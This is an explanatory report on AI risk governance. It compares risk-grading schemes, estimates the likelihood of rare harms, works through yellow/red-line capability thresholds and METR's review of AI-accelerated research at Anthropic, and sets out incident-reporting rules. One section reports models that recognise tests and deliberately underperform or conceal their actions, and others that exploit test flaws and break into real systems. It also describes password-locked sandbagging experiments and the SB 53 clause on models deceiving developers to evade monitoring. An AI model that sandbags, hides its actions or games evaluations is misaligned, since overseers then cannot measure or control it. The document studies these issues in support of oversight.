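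The third version also treats agents as a separate category of risk and has an appendix on managing them. In an interview for 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a programme on China's state broadcaster, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that what an agent does online can now affect the physical world. A scheduled disconnection is one example.

TC260 lists four places where an agent can fail, which gives the supplier a better checklist than the general advice to look for hazards. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or accept a false identity. Its reasoning may drift from the task, so that when told to reduce unpaid debt it starts to prefer disconnecting customers. The tools it calls may return false data. Its memory may be wrong or contaminated, so that the agent attributes one customer's missed payment to another.

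### Where the grades disagree

The supplier's agent receives quite different treatment under the six documents.

| Document | What the grade depends on | Likely result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | The organisation's own risk tolerance | No set grade |
| EU AI Act | Whether the law lists the use | Probably not high-risk |
| EU Code of Practice | What the underlying model can do | No grade for the agent itself |
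| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The sector, and the possible effect on life, safety or rights | Probably high-impact |
| YD/T 7173-2026 | The degree of impact | Low to severe, depending on the hazard |
| Framework 3.0 | Scenario, intelligence and scale | Probably well above the lowest level |

The European result is the most surprising, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not clearly cover the supplier's agent. The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but this refers to systems that protect the network or the people around it, and an agent that chases unpaid bills is unlikely to qualify. *Risk levels*, a guide from Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that also oversees the electricity market, names customer-service chatbots among the applications that "do not present particular risks". That is reasonable for a chatbot that only talks, but the supplier's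 agent can also turn off the heating.

A small change could reverse the result. If the agent also assessed customers' creditworthiness to decide who should get more time to pay, it would probably be high-risk, because credit assessment is on the list. The supplier would then face more duties, even though the added function might reduce disconnections.

South Korea's law lists energy supply as a whole, so it probably covers the agent, although the supplier could argue that billing is a separate activity. If a vendor sold the same agent in Seoul and Berlin, its Korean customer might need a risk-management plan and human supervision, while its German customer might mainly have to tell people that they were talking to a machine.

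Much of the disagreement arises because the documents grade different things. The Code of Practice concerns models, and a model's ability to help with cyberattacks has little bearing on whether a billing agent reads payment records correctly. The AI Act classifies uses. YD/T 7173-2026 grades individual risks, so one agent can have a dozen grades at once. A company's report that its AI is "low risk" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the scheme.

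The documents also differ on whose losses count. 宋's examples from YD/T 7173-2026 concern losses to organisations, whether the company itself or others, while the draft European standard counts harm to people and excludes risks to organisations. One wrongful disconnection causes the supplier only a small loss, even if it kills a customer. An assessor who thinks mainly about the company's revenue and reputation may overlook the customer's ventilator, although no reasonable assessor would call a death a low risk under either document.

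The frameworks rely less on likelihood than the usual definition of risk suggests. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk according to its use, without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. Framework 3.0's three dimensions don't include likelihood directly either. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2025) describes the existing schemes for language models as fragmented and proposes a matrix with three grades, adapted from DREAD, a scoring method that Microsoft engineers developed for computer security. The original DREAD scores, among other things, how easily an attacker could carry out an attack and repeat it, using ease as a proxy for frequency. This works for attacks, but it would not help with an agent that makes mistakes on its own.

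### Can anyone estimate the likelihood?

The supplier's calculation depended on two figures. It can measure one of them, the rate of one wrongful disconnection in 500, precisely enough to act on. If its staff checked 5,000 of the agent's orders and found ten errors, they could say with 95% confidence that the true rate lay between about one in 1,000 and one in 270.

A trial is less able to show that serious harm is rare enough. If each order has a probability p of leading to serious harm, the chance of seeing none in n orders is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a trial of 3,000 orders with no serious harm, the supplier could be 95% confident only that the rate was below one in 1,000. Its own limit is one case in 50 years, or one in 1.2 million orders at 24,000 orders a year. To demonstrate that from experience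 alone, it would need 3.6 million orders without a case, which would take 150 years.

The rule also assumes that the agent and its surroundings stay the same, but the provider may replace the underlying model within months. Even the company that trained a frontier model cannot list in advance what millions of people will do with it, whereas a supplier knows what its agent is for. This is a problem because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, risk assessment normally starts from a system's intended use, and most AI risk standards date from a time when AI systems had narrow purposes.

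#### Modelling the steps

One way to estimate the risk of a rare event is to break it into steps that are common enough to measure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) recommends numerical estimates for AI risks wherever modelling is possible, as in nuclear safety and aviation. Where the error bars would be unacceptably large, it recommends working systematically through scenarios and stating the level of risk clearly without false precision. It argues that modelling shows what risk a system poses, "instead of simply whether a harmful capability exists". This is also a criticism of risk tiers based on capability alone.

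For the supplier, one path to serious harm has four steps. The agent issues a wrongful order (one in 500), a staff member misses the error (one in ten), the household cannot reach anyone to restore the power (one in ten), and someone in the house cannot safely go without it (one in 20). Multiplying these probabilities gives one case of serious harm per million orders, or about one every 42 years. The supplier can check each figure without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

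Multiplying the estimates for each step is only valid if the steps are independent, and here they probably aren't. A faulty software update could produce thousands of wrongful orders in one night, and thousands of customers would then ring at the same time. If none of them got through, the risk per wrongful order would be ten times higher just when there were the most wrongful orders. People in hospital are also more likely than others to miss a bill and to need medical equipment when they come home.

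The nuclear industry's record suggests caution about such models. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study, the first large exercise of this kind, estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Three Mile Island had a partial meltdown in 1979, when American commercial reactors had operated for a combined total of only a few hundred years. One accident cannot refute the estimate, but if the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was only a few per cent.

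But the study had also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on, and at Three Mile Island operators made a small leak worse. The model was more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the total risk. The supplier could reasonably expect the same, using its four steps to decide where to add a safeguard and placing less confidence in the 42-year figure.

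A model of this kind can only include scenarios that somebody has thought of. Past incidents help people identify more, and *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that searches for relevant ones. It compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents, combining matches on features such as technology, sector and type of user with the similarity of the written descriptions, and returns the five closest by default. A language model then drafts scenarios, and the tool gives initial ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency that users can adjust.

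In tests, a language model judge preferred the incidents the tool chose to those chosen by a generic baseline in 86.2% of comparisons. The 21 people who tried the tool also appeared to consider a broader range of risks. These results concern relevance, so they do not show whether products with high likelihood ratings went on to cause more harm, which the supplier would want to know.

The supplier also cannot get a base rate by counting incidents without knowing how many times people used the AI systems. The tool's collection has 346 incidents for the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 for the following 20 months, more than four times as many per month. The increase may be because AI became more dangerous, more people used it, or journalists and researchers recorded more of its failures.

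#### Asking experts

When data are missing, an assessor can ask experts to estimate probabilities, usually separately at first. The experts then see one another's reasons and revise their estimates before the assessor combines them. This procedure makes assumptions visible and prevents the most senior person from deciding the number, but the result is still limited by what the experts collectively know.

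Experts' estimates of risk can differ enormously. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were close. Averaging the two groups' estimates would have given a better figure than the managers' but a worse one than the engineers', which is a reason to ask the people who work directly on a system. At the electricity supplier, that might mean the staff who take calls from disconnected customers.

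For AI, the evidence is less encouraging. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect such a model before 2030, but further testing indicated that one already existed.

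Nobody can check the 1.5% estimate, and it may well be sound. But the experts were wrong by years on the only part of their answer that could be tested, which is a reason to put wide margins of error around the rest. The survey was still useful in practice, because the experts also thought that a set of safeguards would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%, and they can be right about which measures help even if all their absolute numbers are wrong.

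#### Grading by severity alone

The last approach is to leave out likelihood, as YD/T 7173-2026 does when it grades risks by degree of impact. The recitals of the Code of Practice lend this approach some support by invoking the precautionary principle for systemic risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data.

Safety engineers have rated software by the harm its failure could cause for decades. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail and to classify it by the harm that could follow. In aviation, the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft determines how rigorously the software must be developed, because engineers have no accepted way to calculate how often a program will contain a fatal error. AI agents are, if anything, harder to predict than these programs, so this is a good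 precedent for assessing their risk.

Grading risks by their worst outcome puts too many of them in the top grade. Misread payments, impersonation and lost instalment plans can all lead to a house with a ventilator in it being cut off, so the grade would not help the supplier decide which to fix first. The supplier would need its error counts for that, though it could still use severity to decide whether a person must approve each disconnection.

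Severity is also an estimate, and assessors can get it wrong. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, the company classed an unwanted activation of its MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Pilots were unable to do so on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The supplier would make a similar assumption if it graded wrongful disconnection as an inconvenience because customers can have the power restored within an hour by phoning. It could test that assumption first by having someone ring the number on a Sunday night and timing the response.

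## Early-warning indicators and thresholds

A risk assessment becomes outdated as the system, its users and its surroundings change. Organisations use early warning to notice these changes while they can still act on them.

### What makes a warning early

An early warning is a signal that comes before serious harm and leaves time to prevent or limit it. A warning is early only if the lead time, from the signal to the harm, is longer than the response time, which is how long people need to act. Suppose the electricity supplier's billing agent has scheduled a wrongful disconnection for two o'clock, and staff need ten minutes to cancel it. An alert at noon gives them enough time, but an alert at 1:55 leaves only five minutes and is too late to count as an early warning.

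Forecasting differs from early warning because a forecast does not commit anyone to act. A prediction that AI will run most cyberattacks unaided by 2028 becomes part of early warning only when an organisation decides in advance what it will do if the forecast reaches a certain level. Routine monitoring collects figures whether or not anything is wrong. If a supplier counts disputed bills every day but has no threshold, the number may climb for weeks before staff decide that it matters. Detection happens only once an incident has begun, usually too late to protect the first victim.

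A warning that comes after the first harm may still be in time for other people. Earthquake warning systems detect a quake that has already begun and alert cities the shaking has not yet reached, often with only seconds to spare. Similarly, one wrongful disconnection is an incident for the household concerned and can be an early warning for the supplier's other customers.

### Where organisations look for warnings

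Developers look for dangerous capabilities before they release a model. They might test whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or break into a computer network without help. These tests measure what the model can do, so they can give warning before anyone tries to misuse it.

Operators look for precursor signs in systems already in use. For the supplier, these would include a rise in the share of disconnection orders that staff reject, or an agent that keeps trying to open records it has no permission to see. These signs come from real conditions, but they usually leave less time to respond, and an alarm threshold low enough to catch them all will also produce false alarms.

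Governments can watch trends across a country or an industry, such as how quickly the best models improve or how many people report AI-assisted fraud. These trends can give years of notice, but they rarely show which company should act.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends different methods for different kinds of harm. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, and the means to roll a system back or shut it down. Where effects build up slowly, as in employment and education, it recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment. This is sensible, since no test of a single model would reveal a gradual loss of junior jobs that many models cause together.

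### What the texts require

China's national framework, from TC260, includes a principle on preventing loss of control. It calls in general terms for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response that keeps AI under human control, but it sets no indicators or thresholds. TC260 does identify a trend to watch in the preface, where it says that AI has begun to show self-accelerating improvement and that its speed and direction might exceed human foresight and control.

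Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, released version 2.0 of a more concrete framework in July 2026. A red line marks a level of risk that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator that a model should reach before the red line. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, a developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, in the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and control who uses the model. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory applied the scheme to leading models in July 2025, none crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

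Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, need earlier warning than other developers. TC260 points out that nobody can repair every copy of such a model, so a warning after release is of little use to the developer. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI have since written a framework for these models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

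Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to running quick tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, which they may define by, for example, elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. A worrying result can lead to a full risk assessment. The companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, giving a range of dates or a probability distribution and stating their assumptions. The AI Office can later compare these estimates with what happened.

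The experts who led the drafting doubted that the Commission could do similar work itself. They wrote that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and recommended a foresight unit in the AI Office.

Google DeepMind uses two thresholds, much like yellow and red lines. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defines a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. FutureSearch reports that version 3.1 has an alert threshold marginally below the critical level for models that speed up or automate AI research. If a model crosses the alert threshold, the company assesses the risk and responds internally. It does not strictly have to tell the public, though it has announced alerts for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

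In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its upcoming model, Astra, after the model crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in internal tests, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies differ in how often they test and how large a buffer they leave between a test result and the threshold. A larger buffer gives them more warning.

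### How much time a warning leaves

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, a simple formula turns the buffer into time:

lead time = doubling time × log₂(red line ÷ yellow line)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two lines, so the formula needs an indicator on a scale where doubling is meaningful. One candidate is the time horizon, which the independent evaluator METR defines as the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

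Suppose a developer decides that a model able to do a month of skilled work, or 160 hours, would be too dangerous without new safeguards. It sets the red line there and the yellow line at 40 hours. Going from 40 to 160 hours takes two doublings, so the developer has 7.2 months between the two lines. If the yellow line were at 128 hours, the developer would have only about five weeks. An alert threshold "marginally" below a critical level may therefore leave very little time.

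The same buffer used to give much more lead time because the doubling time was longer. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table shows the lead time in days at each rate, counting 3.6 months as 110 days.

| Doubling time | Yellow line at 25% of red | Yellow line at 50% of red | Yellow line at 80% of red |
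|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 420 | 210 | 68 |
| 185 days (2024) | 370 | 185 | 60 |
| 135 days (2025) | 270 | 135 | 43 |
| 110 days (November 2026) | 220 | 110 | 35 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in 2026. Still, a company that has not moved its yellow line in years has probably lost about half its warning time.

The developer also has to subtract delays from the warning time. Tests often understate what a model can do, because later users may have better tools or use more computing power on each task. If the true time horizon is 1.5 times the measured one, the measured result reaches the yellow line log₂(1.5), or 0.58, doublings late, a delay of 2.1 months. If the developer tests every three months, the model may have crossed the line just after the last test, which adds up to three months. Checking the result and deciding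 what to do might take another month. Together, these delays would leave 1.1 of the original 7.2 months, too little time for safeguards that take three months to build.

In this worst case, the developer needs a lead time of 9.1 months. The red line then has to be about 5.8 times the yellow line, which puts the yellow line at roughly 28 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models already reach up to 27 hours, so with this example red line, the developer would have to raise the alarm almost immediately.

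A time horizon is also only a proxy for danger. It is measured on tasks whose results are easy to check, and models are weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. A yellow line based on coding tasks could therefore trigger a warning too early for harms that depend on good judgment about what to try next, but it could be about right for harms that depend on fast, accurate code.

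### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which would shrink if AI sped up the research that produces new models. Anthropic has a threshold for this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to, for example, faster growth in computing power.

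In May 2026, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report on these risks did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's model, and METR thought the sample and questions revealed little about the overall risk. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. From the figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

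METR had meanwhile begun a larger investigation inside Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

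The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

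METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work.

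A twelvefold personal speed-up and a doubling of overall progress could both be real. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important in finding better algorithms, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total, and that would take four to nine times as much labour. If this is right, researchers' productivity should rise well before overall progress does. It would be a good early-warning indicator if someone could measure it more reliably than with a Slack poll.

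METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

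Anthropic's public position on whether it had met the threshold changed within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three documents. In a share prospectus, Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In an amended prospectus of 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models.

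Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Relying on expectation is also reasonable in an early-warning system, since a company that waits to observe the doubling has no lead time left. But outsiders cannot check an expectation the way they can check a benchmark score.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic should have declared sooner that it had crossed the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already had. But the threshold is defined relative to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, while METR's baseline is the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of that period, which could make the later increase look larger. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took 118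 days to say so, slightly longer than METR's time horizon takes to double.

Readers cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show other labs how to develop AI faster. His argument has some merit, since the threshold concerns the danger of faster AI development. A regulator could avoid the problem by reviewing the evidence confidentially.

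Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the doubling time of the time horizon fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the horizon would go from a yellow line at 40 hours to the red line at 160 hours in 3.6 months, and the deductions would use up all of that time.

### Sudden jumps

One objection to all such thresholds is that AI may not improve smoothly. A model that brought eight months of ordinary progress at once would pass both the 40-hour and 160-hour thresholds, and its developer would get no warning.

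Progress has been smoother than this so far, at least as seen from inside the companies. In August 2025 Greenblatt observed that companies had greatly scaled up training without any very large jumps in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. That argument doesn't fit once the unreleased models are included. Some jumps may therefore be apparent only to people who see just the released models. This is a good reason to test models during development, as the EU's Code of Practice requires, and to show the results to outside evaluators.

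Danger can rise sharply even when ability improves gradually. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of its attacks. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A developer who tests only the whole attack will see a sudden jump. Tracking success at each step can give earlier warning, but the developer has to know the steps in advance, and attackers may find a different route.

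Even steady progress can surprise experts. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A company that used such a forecast to set its yellow line would have put it too close to its red line.

### Models that recognise a test

TC260 describes cases reported in the industry in which models recognised a test environment and then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, which delays a warning. In other cases, models exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, and broke into real external systems in the process. Such inflated scores can trigger a false warning.

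A developer can allow for ordinary understatement with a fixed factor, such as the 1.5 used above, but no fixed factor covers deliberate underperformance. A model could score well below the yellow line when its real ability is past the red line.

Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model's test results are misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an AI system reviewed the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out as it worked. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. However, evaluators can only learn from written reasoning while it reflects what the model is doing, and the checklist depends on honest and well-informed answers from the company.

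Developers can also try to use further training to reveal an ability that a model is hiding. In 2024 Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built models that did badly on a task unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. But those models did not resist the training, and a more capable model might.

### Thresholds set by the companies they bind

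Companies set most of the thresholds for frontier models themselves, and a company with a model ready to sell has a reason to set a threshold just above that model's capabilities. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind gave no details of the "ongoing analysis" behind its critical capability levels. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic brought three new versions of its policy into effect from 29 April to 8 July 2026. Frequent revision makes it harder to hold a company to its promises, though it may be right in a field that moves this fast.

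The best argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that developers know their models better than anyone and can change a poor indicator quickly. Developers also sometimes act against their commercial interest, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra. Anthropic's declaration is weaker evidence, because readers of a share prospectus may welcome faster progress.

Outside review can correct some of the bias. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions at Anthropic, and it said publicly that the company's August report had probably been too cautious about how close the threshold was. But its review came out in November, when the July models were almost four months old.

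Governments could set the lines themselves, but they would need people who can test frontier models. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were relatively weak in technical evaluation. A regulator with few such experts could instead let each company choose its own indicator, but require it to state how many months its yellow line leaves after deductions and to justify the calculation.

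## What counts as an AI incident and when it must be reported

When an early warning fails or comes too late, the organisation has to decide whether what happened was an incident and whether the law requires it to tell anyone. Public databases tend to define incidents broadly because their editors want to collect as many cases as possible, while lawmakers define them narrowly because companies can be fined for failing to report. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU, California and New York laws don't define "incident" in general, but only the more serious events that companies must report.

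### The definitions, clause by clause

For the OECD, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be:

- injury or damage to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

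The definition sets no minimum severity, so even a minor injury such as a sprained wrist counts, but the harm must have happened. The OECD calls an event that could have caused harm but did not an "AI hazard", using "hazard" more narrowly than risk assessment does.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". Its editors can record a case from a newspaper report before anyone has established what the system did. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a similar collection, also accepts events that could cause harm, but it requires all events to be sudden and to become public. Read strictly, this requirement excludes the case of a hiring tool that has marked down older applicants for years without public notice.

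Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" to cover much the same harms as the OECD's definition, but most of them must be more severe to count. Harm to health must be serious or fatal, and harm to property or the environment must be serious. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible". Read literally, this requires both, so an AI fault that blacked out a city for ten hours would not meet this clause, because the power came back, although a death during the blackout would count separately. The clause on fundamental rights has no qualifier such as "serious", so one unlawful rejection by a hiring tool could be enough. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this definition, as the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

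California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
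- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

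These thresholds produce odd results. If a model escapes its developer's control and injures one person, that is a critical safety incident. If a model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 40 people, that probably isn't one, because the definition of catastrophic risk requires at least 51 casualties. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage might also fall outside the definition if a hacker closely supervised the model and nobody was hurt.

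The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four-part definition.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | How grave must it be? | Can small harms add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes | No minimum | Yes, through "series of events" |
| AI Incident Database | No | No minimum | Yes, in practice |
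| AIAAIC Repository | No | A disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Not stated |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Serious, except for rights infringements | Unclear |
| SB 53, RAISE and Illinois | Yes, except for deception | From one injury to more than 50 casualties, depending on the clause | Not towards the catastrophic threshold |

### Adding small harms together

Suppose the electricity supplier's billing agent overcharged each of its 500,000 customers by €10, or €5 million in total. Under the OECD's definition, this could be one incident, since a series of events led to harm to property. The EU text doesn't specify whether "serious harm to property" refers to each customer's loss or to the total. The agent probably isn't a high-risk system, in which case its provider would have nothing to report anyway. In California, the total is far below the $1 billion threshold, and accidental overcharging isn't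 among the acts that the law lists.

The EU's term "widespread infringement" comes closest to a rule for adding up harms to individuals. The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the start of the definition: an act contrary to EU law that "has harmed or is likely to harm the collective interests of individuals". The full definition also requires the effects to reach several member states. A hiring tool that discriminated against women in four member states would probably qualify, and its provider would then have two days to report it.

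It is less clear whether a provider must report a widespread infringement that is not also a serious incident, though a cautious provider would. The words "is likely to harm" suggest that a provider might have to report before anyone has been harmed. But the Act mentions widespread infringements only when it shortens the deadline for reporting serious incidents, which must involve harm or an infringement of fundamental rights.

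The people who run incident databases have to decide how many cases to put in one entry. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two entries covered two cases, but the twelve covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025, because a few summarised very large numbers of conversations. The number of entries therefore grew sixfold, while the estimated number of cases grew at least five-thousandfold. Neither figure accounts for how many more people used chatbots in 2025.

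### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems that it alone supervises | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No practical effect until December 2027 |
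| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of such models that have signed it | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In use, voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | In force |
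| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after reasonable belief | From 1 January 2027 |
| China, generative AI and deep-synthesis rules | Providers of these services | Internet regulator and other authorities | Promptly, with no set number of days | In force |
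| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | Authorities that depend on the type of operator | Hours | In force |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Science ministry | None for individual incidents | In force |

#### The European Union

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the number of days in the table. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 73*, the count begins when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A provider could therefore lose part of its time if a hospital that used its system was slow to tell it about the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it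 later. It then has to investigate, but it must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

Under Article 73, providers already subject to equivalent reporting rules in other EU laws need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example from finance.

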